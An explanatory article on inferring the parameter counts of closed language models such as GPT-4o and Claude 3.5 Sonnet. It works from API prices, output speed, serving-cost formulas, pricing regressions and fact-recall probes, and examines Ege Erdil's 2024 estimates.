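# Estimating the size of closed language models from API prices and inference speed

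## What did the December 2024 post claim, and how did it reach its figures?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are the units in which it reads and writes text, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to improve its predictions. A model's size is its number of parameters. Larger models have generally been more capable, and they cost more to train and run, so size is one of the first things an outsider wants to know about a model.

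Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and count them. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's service, usually an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive text back. The developer charges one price per million tokens the model reads and another, usually higher, per million tokens it writes, called the output price. Customers can also measure the output speed, which is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Price and speed are among the few quantities that outsiders can observe for a closed model.

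GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model without a disclosed parameter count, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. Other companies also withhold such information. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. Outsiders therefore have to infer size, and some have tried methods that don't rely on price. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026), for example, uses how much well-known text a model can reproduce.

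On 13 December 2024, Ege Erdil published the best-known estimates of model size based on price and speed. He was then a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) argued that the leading models had shrunk considerably since GPT-4. It put OpenAI's GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Neither company has confirmed a figure. The post was the second issue of a weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, which Erdil described in *Announcing Gradient Updates* (2024) as less formal than a full paper. According to the newsletter's home page, the posts reflect their authors' views, and Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse them.

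### The trend and the leak

Erdil began with the growth in model size. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion, an increase of about 1,500 times (the post rounds it to 1,000). GPT-4 came two years and nine months after GPT-3 and had ten times as many parameters. Erdil estimated that if even this slower growth had continued, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, around four times as many as GPT-4. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since four times GPT-4's 1.8 trillion is a little over 7 trillion, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

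OpenAI published the sizes of GPT-1 and GPT-3. The figure for GPT-4 comes from a leak. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the PyTorch library, replied that he might have heard the same. On 10 July Patel and Wong (2023) published a fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for paying subscribers of SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI. Its details soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists them: about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 "experts" of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token.

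A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts splits much of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its size can therefore be given as total parameters, which are all those it stores, or active parameters, which are those it uses for a given token. *GPT-4's details are leaked*, an online copy of the SemiAnalysis summary, also reports roughly 55 billion parameters that every token shares. That gives about 1.83 trillion total parameters (16 × 111 billion + 55 billion) and about 277 billion active ones (2 × 111 billion + 55 billion), so each token uses about 15% of the model's parameters.

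Hotz and SemiAnalysis agree on the total number of parameters but disagree on how they are arranged. They may not be independent sources, since the rumour was already circulating among insiders. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters in a keynote, and many viewers took it to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). The keynote suggests the leaked total may be right, but it is not a statement by OpenAI.

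Still, the leak was far better than estimates made by reasoning alone. One commenter in the online discussion *GPT 4 specs 1 trillion parameters* used scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training, to estimate about 400 billion parameters. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied scaling laws to a graph in OpenAI's report and got about 17 trillion, more than forty times as many. The paper noted how much training text such a model would have needed, and guessed at a mixture of experts instead.

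### Small models that beat GPT-4

Erdil's first piece of evidence came from open-weight models, whose sizes are public. On a quality index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the two best at the time were Mistral Large 2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both scored above the original GPT-4 and above Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's earlier flagship. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* lists 123 billion parameters, all active, so the model is dense. Llama 3.3 is also dense, with 70 billion. Meta said it performed about as well as the company's own 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Willison (2024), in *Meta AI release Llama 3.3*, called a bold claim. Willison also pointed to a 43-gigabyte copy, small enough to try on a laptop. Such copies are quantized, which means they store each parameter with fewer bits.

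Over the longer period from 2022 to 2024, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, also shrank from 540 billion parameters to 3.8 billion, according to Scientific American.

This is solid evidence that a developer in late 2024 could match GPT-4 with a fraction of its parameters. It doesn't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, since they might have kept their models large and used the same advances to make them even better. Erdil needed evidence about the closed models themselves to answer that question.

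### From price and speed to 200 billion

The post gives the following speeds and prices, all for requests with short inputs. The last column shows where each model's size comes from.

| Model | Output speed (tokens per second) | Output price (per million tokens) | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (leak) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | no estimate |
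| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100–150 | $10 | about 200 billion (estimate) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (estimate) |

Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4 because it cost a sixth as much as GPT-4 and ran two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. That ranking is reasonable, but the comparison can't give a parameter count, because a price also includes whatever margin the seller chooses. Among open-weight models, whose sizes are known, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that listed prices did not simply rise with total parameters, and that models with similar active parameter counts could have different prices.

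To get a number, Erdil used a model of what it costs to run GPT-4 on the H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. A provider can process many users' requests together (a large batch size), which makes each token cheaper but makes each user wait longer. Processing fewer requests at once, or spreading the work over more chips, produces tokens faster but at a higher cost per token. The speed-cost frontier is the lowest achievable cost at each speed. A smaller model has a better frontier because it can be faster at the same cost or cheaper at the same speed.

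The post's chart shows these frontiers for GPT-4 and for several hypothetical scaled-down versions of it. The curves come from an internal Epoch model, and they price an hour of H200 time at $3, which stands for what the chip could have earned in other work. (Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, later set out the equations of a model of this kind.)

Erdil then placed GPT-4o on the chart using its speed and price. OpenAI was serving it at over 100 tokens per second, which Erdil thought was comfortably within the hardware's limits. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens, so its costs were presumably well below that. Erdil gave no figure for the markup, the ratio of the price to the cost of the hardware time. He wrote only that, depending on the markup, GPT-4o was "probably somewhere around an eighth of the size of GPT-4". An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion,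 which the post rounds to 200 billion.

Erdil added that the estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion parameters. This is a warning that the method is rough, not a confidence interval, so the true value could lie outside the range. In Epoch AI's *Large scale AI models*, a database of notable systems, even the label "Confident" means accurate only within a factor of 3, and "Speculative" means within a factor of 30.

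The 200 billion figure counts total parameters, and Erdil gave no figure for active ones. If GPT-4o kept the leaked ratio of active to total parameters, it would use only about 35 billion per token, whereas a dense model of the same size would use all 200 billion. The post's opening applies the estimate to "the original GPT-4o", but the speed and price behind it are those of the November 2024 release. If OpenAI changed the model's size between the two releases, the estimate would describe the later one.

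The estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o relies on the leak for the shape of the network, above all the small share of parameters that each token uses. A denser GPT-4o would have to be smaller in total to run as fast at the same cost. If the leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 were wrong, the statement that GPT-4o is an eighth of its size would be wrong too. The 200 billion might still be right, since the curve that fitted GPT-4o describes a hypothetical model of about that size, whatever the size of GPT-4.

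### The weaker case for 400 billion

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower than GPT-4o and cost 50% more, so Erdil took it to be the larger of the two. Sonnet's speed, unlike GPT-4o's, was not hard to reconcile with a model of GPT-4's size. Erdil thought a very well optimised setup might be able to serve the original GPT-4 at 60 tokens per second and break even at $15 per million tokens, so the hardware barely rules out 1.8 trillion parameters for Sonnet.

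Erdil also assumed that Anthropic charged a significant markup, in which case its costs were well under $15 per million tokens and the model was well under GPT-4's size. The post doesn't say how large the markup was. In the 2025 paper, Erdil calculated that GPT-4 could run at 61 tokens per second for $4.53 per million tokens on Nvidia's slightly older H100 chips at $2 an hour. The calculation assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks several at a time. At that cost, a price of $15 would be a markup of more than three times on a model as large as GPT-4. The price therefore rules out a model of that size only if Anthropic's markup was even higher.

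Erdil also noted that Sonnet's speed did not fall much even with 100,000 tokens of text in its context. He did not explain why this matters, but his reasoning was presumably that a steady speed suggests the hardware had capacity to spare. For each new token, the hardware has to read the parameters and the stored results for all the text so far, so a model that already strained it would slow down noticeably as the text grew. The steady speed could also mean that Anthropic had found a compact way of storing those results, which would reveal little about the number of parameters.

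Erdil called his figure of 400 billion parameters for Sonnet a guess, and elsewhere in the post used the word "speculatively" for it. He based the GPT-4o figure on a comparison of two curves, only one of which fit, but for Sonnet he relied on his judgement of how far below GPT-4's size to go. The post's summary says both models are probably "an order of magnitude smaller" than GPT-4, which describes GPT-4o much better than Sonnet, since the Sonnet figure is only 4.5 times smaller.

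### Why the models would have shrunk

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted at a shift away from ever-larger models in April 2023, when he likened the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks, as The Decoder recalled in its article on the post. Erdil offered four explanations for why the leading developers may have moved to smaller models.

The post's first explanation for smaller models is demand. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it, and after ChatGPT and GPT-4 the number of users grew far beyond what the companies had probably expected. This makes it sensible to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than would minimize the training cost of reaching the same ability. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.3's 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, while the leaked figures for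 GPT-4 are 1.8 trillion parameters and about 13 trillion tokens. Patel and Wong had made the same argument in July 2023, writing that running models cost several times more than training them. Erdil also included distillation under this heading. In distillation, a small model learns to match a larger one, for instance by training on text the larger one has written. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both likely made this way, though the post offers no direct evidence.

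A change in theory also favoured smaller models. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, favoured far more text per parameter than the laws Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020, which favoured bigger models. Developers who switched to the Chinchilla laws built smaller models for the same money, even if they didn't consider how many people would use them.

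The third explanation is test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering. Developers once considered a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. A model that writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for each token it shows has to be much faster, and a smaller model generates those extra tokens faster and more cheaply.

The last factor is synthetic data, which is training text that models generate. Producing good synthetic data takes a lot of computation, so a developer can use more computation per training token without changing the model's size. Erdil compared this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that generated its own training games.

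Not all of these pressures would last. The switch to the Chinchilla laws could happen only once, and Erdil doubted that demand would keep growing as fast as it had after GPT-4. Better chips would also make larger models affordable again. Erdil therefore expected the next generation to return to GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it, and ended the post with two probability forecasts about future model sizes.

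## Why do price and speed say anything about size?

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. A larger model requires more of both, so the provider must either accept a lower speed or pay for more chips. Erdil's 2025 paper gives the equations behind this kind of cost model, and they show how tightly price and speed constrain the parameter count.

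### Reading the parameters

The paper begins with a dense model on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. The time the GPU needs to produce one token for every request in a batch is

token latency = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

N is the number of parameters and p is the number of bytes per parameter, so pN is the size of the model in memory. B is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the GPU can read per second. C is the number of arithmetic operations the GPU can do per second, and b is the batch size. Each parameter takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The GPU can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the speed.

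Each user in the batch receives one token per step, so the output speed is one divided by the latency. If the GPU costs r dollars per second, then

cost per token = r × latency / b = r × max(pN/(Bb), 2N/C)

At small batch sizes, reading the parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Extra requests then add no time, because one reading serves the whole batch. But the arithmetic grows with every request, and once it takes longer than the reading, a bigger batch slows every request without making tokens cheaper. The two times are equal at a batch size of b = pC/(2B), where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C is the chip's arithmetic speed in operations per second, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For Nvidia's H100, that is about 300 requests, whatever the size of the model.

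In *Reiner Pope* (2026), a lecture published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the former Google engineer Reiner Pope derived the same two terms and also arrived at about 300. He said this figure had stayed fairly stable across three generations of Nvidia chips, and that serving users one at a time could cost a thousand times as much as serving them in batches. Pope now runs a chip start-up in which Patel has invested.

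An example that is not from the paper shows how much these formulas leave undetermined. Suppose a provider runs a dense model with 200 billion one-byte parameters on eight H100s, each of which reads 3.3 terabytes per second and costs $2 an hour. If communication between the GPUs took no time, they would read the whole model in 7.6 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 132 tokens per second. At a batch size of 100, a million tokens would cost the provider about $0.34.

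That speed is in the middle of GPT-4o's range, but GPT-4o's price of $10 is 30 times the cost. The same price and speed would also fit a batch size of 10 and a markup of 3. They would even fit a model nine times as large, about the size of GPT-4, on 72 GPUs with a batch size of 100 and a markup of 3.3.

Real hardware runs slower than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared such predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and found the predictions too optimistic by a factor of five on average. The best fit assumed that the GPUs achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and lost 5 milliseconds per step. With those figures, the model in the example would run at about 33 tokens per second instead of 132, and a million tokens would cost about $1.34. Erdil's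 paper assumes 75% of the rated bandwidth, but it accounts separately for communication between GPUs, which Epoch's 30% includes.

### Why more chips don't buy unlimited speed

If nine times as many GPUs could really run a model nine times as large at the same speed, speed alone would reveal nothing about size. Communication prevents this. When several GPUs share a model, each does part of the work in every layer, and they have to combine their results before they can continue. The paper assumes four such exchanges per layer, with a delay that grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, G. For batches small enough that reading takes longer than arithmetic, this gives approximately

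token latency ≈ pN/(GB) + 2t√G

where t is the delay for one hop between GPUs, added up over all the exchanges in all the layers. More GPUs shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The sum is lowest when G = (pN/(Bt))^(2/3), and the latency is then 3 × t^(2/3) × (pN/B)^(1/3). With two-byte parameters and a microsecond per hop, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s. GPT-4, with the leaked architecture, reaches only 56 tokens per second, on 173.

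Doubling N on its own raises this minimum latency by 26%, the cube root of two. But t depends on the number of layers, and larger models usually have more layers. In dense models, the number of layers has grown roughly as the fourth root of N. Latency then grows as N^(1/6) × N^(1/3) = √N, so speed falls as 1/√N, and a model four times as large should run half as fast.

The rule fits the available data well. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, it predicts 135 for a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Erdil found both consistent with the speeds of leading providers on Nvidia hardware. Google's best times for its PaLM models, on its own chips, were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil warned against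 giving this agreement too much weight, because the simple model behind the rule omits several effects that should slow large models further, and the omissions seem to cancel out.

Running models at top speed is expensive, so most providers run them slower. The paper's full model includes the time it takes to move data between GPUs, which grows with the batch size, so fast service needs small batches, which are expensive. It also adds about 11 microseconds of fixed delay per exchange. For GPT-4's 120 layers, this delay adds up to 5 milliseconds per token, which would keep it below 200 tokens per second on any number of H100s unless the provider used speculative decoding. The paper finds the speed-cost frontier by trying many combinations of GPU count and batch size and keeping the cheapest at each speed.

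### From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o

We can use the square-root rule to check the post without prices. GPT-4o ran at 100–150 tokens per second and GPT-4 Turbo at about 55, so GPT-4o was 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast. By the rule, Turbo was therefore larger by the square of that ratio, or 3.3 to 7.4 times as large. If Turbo had GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o had about 240 to 545 billion.

Erdil's 200 billion is just below that range. Turbo cost half as much as GPT-4, so it may have been smaller, which would lower the range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 60 tokens per second, was barely faster than Turbo, so the same rule puts it at about 1.5 trillion, far above the post's 400 billion.

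These comparisons assume that the providers used the same hardware, number format and batch size for each model, and used speculative decoding for all of them or for none. They also assume that the models had a similar number of layers relative to their width and a similar share of parameters active for each token. Because the rule squares the speed ratio, if something other than size makes a model twice as fast, the estimate comes out four times too small.

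### Other ways to make a model faster

Speculative decoding alone can double the speed, because the large model can produce several tokens each time its parameters are read. If the small model drafts five tokens per pass and the large one accepts each with a probability of 80%, the paper's formula gives an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass. For Llama 3.1 405B with two-byte parameters, Erdil calculated a speed of 35 tokens per second at $6.54 per million tokens without speculative decoding, and 71 tokens per second at $7.33 with it. By 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best implementations roughly tripled the speed at a fixed batch size.

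The leading provider of Llama 3 70B was faster for its price than the paper's frontier allowed without speculative decoding, even assuming the provider had quantized the model to one byte per parameter. An outsider who didn't know the model's size and ignored speculative decoding would have concluded that it had fewer than 70 billion parameters.

Quantization has a similar effect. Reading time depends only on the product pN, so halving the bytes per parameter reduces it as much as halving the number of parameters. In the paper's calculations for Llama 3 70B, going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens.

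Better hardware also makes a model look smaller. Erdil compared Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 and found that each generation raised speed by about 25% at a given cost, which is enough to change a size estimate by a factor of about 1.6. According to Epoch AI's summary of the result, faster memory alone helps less, because speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A different kind of chip can have a much larger effect. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips that produces up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. Under the square-root rule, that version would appear almost 200 times smaller than the standard one, although the model is the same.

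Long inputs give the GPUs more to read, because the stored results for the earlier text also take up memory. For Mistral Large 2, these results take up about 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. The model's parameters take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than seven such requests in a batch, the GPUs spend more time reading stored results than parameters. Reading the stored results alone costs about $6 per million output tokens.

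The post's speeds and prices are for short inputs, which avoids most of this problem. Sonnet's steady speed on long inputs could come from storing little data per token, which large models can also do. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, stores only about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2, though it has over five times as many parameters.

Providers choose the batch size, and developers now sell the same model at more than one speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the output speed from an unchanged model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that this cost six times the standard price for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-4o at $17 per million output tokens, with a guarantee of more than 80 tokens per second. Pope attributed such options mainly to smaller batches.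 A speed difference of 2.5 times would change a size estimate sixfold.

The ratio of output to input prices gives a clue to the batch size. Pope told Patel that output tokens typically cost three to five times as much as input tokens. A model processes many input tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but it generates output one token at a time, and most of that time goes to reading from memory. If prices follow costs, a ratio of five means that reading from memory takes about five times as long as arithmetic during output, so the batch is well below the crossover point. This is weak evidence because developers can set the two prices however they like.

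### How a mixture of experts hides its size

In a mixture of experts, the arithmetic for each token depends only on the active parameters, but different tokens in a batch need different experts. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts, the chance that a batch of b tokens leaves a given expert idle is (1 − 1/s)^b. In a large batch this is close to zero, so the GPUs read nearly all of the model's parameters at every step. The whole batch shares that reading, so its cost per token shrinks as the batch grows. Pope estimated that arithmetic takes as long as reading when the batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. A provider with enough users to fill batches of that size pays mostly for active parameters.

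The extra parameters need not slow the service much either. A provider can put different experts on different GPUs and send each token only to the few experts it needs. Beyond a certain point, adding GPUs to this setup adds little or no communication, and Erdil judged that the setup needs far less of it than splitting every layer among the same number of GPUs.

Developers have a reason to make their models sparser, so that each token activates a smaller share of the parameters. Pope cited experiments in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters performed as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. The sparse model needed roughly a quarter of the arithmetic but had many more total parameters, a tradeoff Pope considered worthwhile for any provider with enough users.

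The main limit on a model's total size is memory capacity. Pope told Patel that total size depends on how many GPUs have fast links to one another. Eight H100s, the usual group in 2024, have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs has over 13 terabytes. The limit is not absolute, since GPT-4 at its leaked size would not fit on eight H100s even at one byte per parameter.

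### DeepSeek-V3 as a test of the estimates

DeepSeek-V3 came out two weeks after the post. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. That is close to the 35 billion or so that GPT-4o would use if it were exactly an eighth of GPT-4's size and kept the leaked proportions. The paper gives the speed and cost at which a provider would serve several models on H100s at $2 an hour:

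| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Output speed (tokens per second) | Cost (per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4, 16-bit | 1.8 trillion (leak) | 277 billion (leak) | 61 | $4.53 |

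These are hardware costs, not prices. Each row is one point on a model's frontier. Erdil chose that point by assuming that customers would pay many times more for a token that arrives twice as fast. He set the strength of this preference for speed to match the speeds and prices of real providers.

DeepSeek-V3's speed is within GPT-4o's range, and its cost is a ninth of GPT-4o's price. Llama 3 70B is almost as fast and cheaper still. GPT-4o's price and speed are therefore compatible with anything from 70 billion to 671 billion total parameters, depending on how sparse the model was and how much OpenAI charged above cost. For example, if GPT-4o had 35 billion active parameters and was as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, its total would be about 630 billion. The range is much wider than the post's margin of a factor of 2 in either direction.

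All the speeds in the table assume speculative decoding with an 80% acceptance rate. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 might run at about half the speed for the same cost, and would match GPT-4o less easily. The post doesn't mention speculative decoding, but its curves seem to show higher costs than the paper's. In the post's best case, GPT-4 breaks even at about 60 tokens per second and $15 per million tokens. The paper's cost at almost the same speed is $4.53, or $6.80 at the post's rate of $3 an hour. With the paper's curves, Erdil would probably have estimated a larger size for GPT-4o, because a larger model could have met the same price and speed.

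The paper supports the claim that GPT-4o was not simply GPT-4 served more efficiently. It estimates that GPT-4 could generate at most 106 tokens per second, even with speculative decoding and no regard for cost, and that this would take 460 H100s serving one request at a time. GPT-4o ran at up to 150 tokens per second, for a sixth of GPT-4's price. It must have been much smaller or much sparser than GPT-4, but price and speed can't show which.

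The evidence for Sonnet is weaker. Two models in the table run at almost the same speed as Sonnet, one with 405 billion parameters and the other, GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion, so speed doesn't show which size is closer to Sonnet's. Sonnet's price would be a markup of about 11 times on the cost of the smaller model and just over three times on the cost of GPT-4.

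## How do the estimates compare with known sizes and rival estimates?

Outsiders don't know OpenAI's or Anthropic's markup, but they can check how closely prices follow size among open-weight models, which many companies sell access to.

### Prices of models of known size

Aaron Scher made this comparison in *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took prices from Artificial Analysis in December 2024 or January 2025, around the time of Erdil's post. On Deep Infra, a relatively cheap provider, size accounted for about 90% of the variation in price among dense models (R² = 0.904).

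Prices varied much more between providers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cheapest provider charged $0.20 per million tokens, the median provider about $0.70 and the most expensive $2.90. The range for the 405B version was $0.90 to $9.50, so some customers paid about three times as much for the 70B model as others paid for the 405B one. Prices also varied within a single provider. Amazon charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size. Scher found these gaps confusing and suggested that some customers pay for reliability or buy from the cloud company they already use.

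To get closer to costs, Scher took the lowest price that any provider charged for each of nine dense models, on the theory that competition pushes prices down towards cost. A straight line fitted these prices well:

price per million tokens ≈ $0.03 + $0.02 × (parameters / 10 billion)

The formula uses a blended price, assuming three input tokens for every output token. On that basis, GPT-4o cost $4.38 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6.00. Scher calculated that the line reaches those prices at 2 trillion and 2.8 trillion parameters, respectively, though the rounded coefficients above give slightly higher figures. Using GPT-4o's output price of $10 instead would wrongly give about 5 trillion.

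Scher treated these sizes as upper limits, the largest dense models that providers could serve at those prices without a loss, and expected the real models to be smaller. The true limits may be higher, because the cheapest providers may be selling at a profit. DeepSeek, one of the cheapest sellers of its own models, reported that its theoretical revenue at list prices was more than six times its costs. If other low prices also include a profit, a provider could serve an even larger model for $4.38 without a loss.

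The limit can be very loose. GPT-4's blended price of $37.50 corresponds to a dense model of about 17 trillion parameters, almost ten times the leaked total. Scher assumed that GPT-4 cost as much to run as a dense model with 950 billion parameters, and calculated that OpenAI had charged 18 times the price on the line for that size. The markup fell to a factor of 4.5 with Together AI's prices as the baseline, and to 2 with Microsoft Azure's.

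The same line shows the markups that Erdil's estimates imply. A dense model with 200 billion parameters would sell for about $0.43 at the cheapest provider, a tenth of GPT-4o's price. One with 400 billion would sell for about $0.83, a seventh of Sonnet's price. Those markups are possible, but the models could also be larger and the markups smaller. If the two companies had charged the same markup, their prices alone would imply that Sonnet is only about 1.4 times as large as GPT-4o. Erdil's ratio of two therefore depends on Sonnet's lower speed, or on a guess that Anthropic charged a smaller markup.

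Price is harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's data covered five that were sold by several providers. Three cost as much as a dense model between their active and total sizes, and the other two cost more than a dense model of their total size. A size inferred from such a model's price is therefore likely to match neither its active nor its total parameter count.

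### Later studies of price

In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, a June 2026 conference paper, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti used a database of about 276 models and fitted a power law to the input prices of those with known sizes. On logarithmic scales, size explained 46% of the variation in price overall and 58% among models from 2026. Scher found that size explained much more of the variation on Deep Infra, where one company set all the prices.

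The estimates are far too high to be credible. Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at 46 trillion parameters, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion, and GPT-5.2 Pro at about 145,000 trillion. Premoli and colleagues thought the second figure was probably wrong and attributed it to a price far outside the range of their data.

The problem also occurs at less extreme prices. In their data, price rises much more slowly than size, so a small difference in price implies a large difference in size. Their results imply that doubling the price multiplies the estimate by about four on the 2026 curve and by about eight on the 2025 curve. The method therefore estimates 74 trillion parameters for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but 11 trillion for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, even though GPT-5.4 costs more. The method also treats a closed model's markup as extra parameters.

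A developer's prices may follow its costs only loosely. In the same data, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026, the same as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Serving a model of a given size had become cheaper in the meantime, so either the newer Sonnet was more expensive to run or Anthropic's markup had grown.

Providers of open-weight models may also copy the developer's prices. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, which found that parameter counts alone don't explain price, examined a sample of services from late 2025. Most providers charged close to the developer's official price for popular models, but their speeds differed widely. This pricing differs from the tenfold gaps that Scher found a year earlier, but it isn't a better guide to size, because a provider that copies a price adds no new information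 about what the model costs to run.

The differences in speed matter just as much for Erdil's method. When a routing service chose among providers of DeepSeek-V3.2, average output speed was about 90% higher than on DeepSeek's own service. Under the square-root rule, that difference would change a size estimate by a factor of 3.6, even though the model was nominally the same. Several of the researchers worked for the company that ran the routing service and supplied the data, so they had an interest in showing that providers differ.

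### The figures in Microsoft's medical paper

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models could find and correct errors in clinical notes. Its descriptions of the models put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 175 billion. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington published the paper in late December 2024 or early January 2025.

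Ben Abacha and colleagues wrote that they had taken the sizes only from public articles and could not vouch for them. By that account, the first figure is not inside information that confirms Erdil's estimate, even though Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI. Their footnote lists blogs and websites, including LifeArchitect, which publishes its own estimates of model sizes. The article on Claude they cite dates from August 2024, two months before Anthropic released the version of Sonnet they tested.

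The footnote doesn't show which source supplied which number, so the 200 billion may or may not come from Erdil. Either way, it is not a new measurement. The 175 billion for Sonnet deserves little weight, since it is less than half of Erdil's figure and equals the published size of GPT-3.

### Estimating size from recalled facts

A more independent approach is to measure how much a model has memorized. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from the idea that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to memorize the year an obscure museum opened. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that can recall more obscure facts should have more parameters.

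Li wrote 1,400 questions with the help of language models and public databases, and used six models of increasing ability to sort them into seven levels of difficulty. A question's level depends on the weakest model that could answer it, and the hardest level contains the questions that none of them could answer. The easiest level includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about where a minor river in northern Russia ends.

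Li then tested open-weight models of known size, 89 in the first version of the paper and 93 in the revised one. The revised version gives the line

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures its accuracy and solves for N. An error of five percentage points in accuracy is enough to double or halve the estimate.

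For mixtures of experts, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). The method therefore complements price and speed, which give little information about a sparse model's total size. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. However, Li had excluded some models that refused too many questions or whose later training had damaged their recall, and a closed model could have either problem without outsiders knowing.

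### The dispute over Li's scoring

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-4o had 720 billion parameters and GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a difficult level. Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found that the code raised these negative scores to zero, although the paper said they stayed negative.

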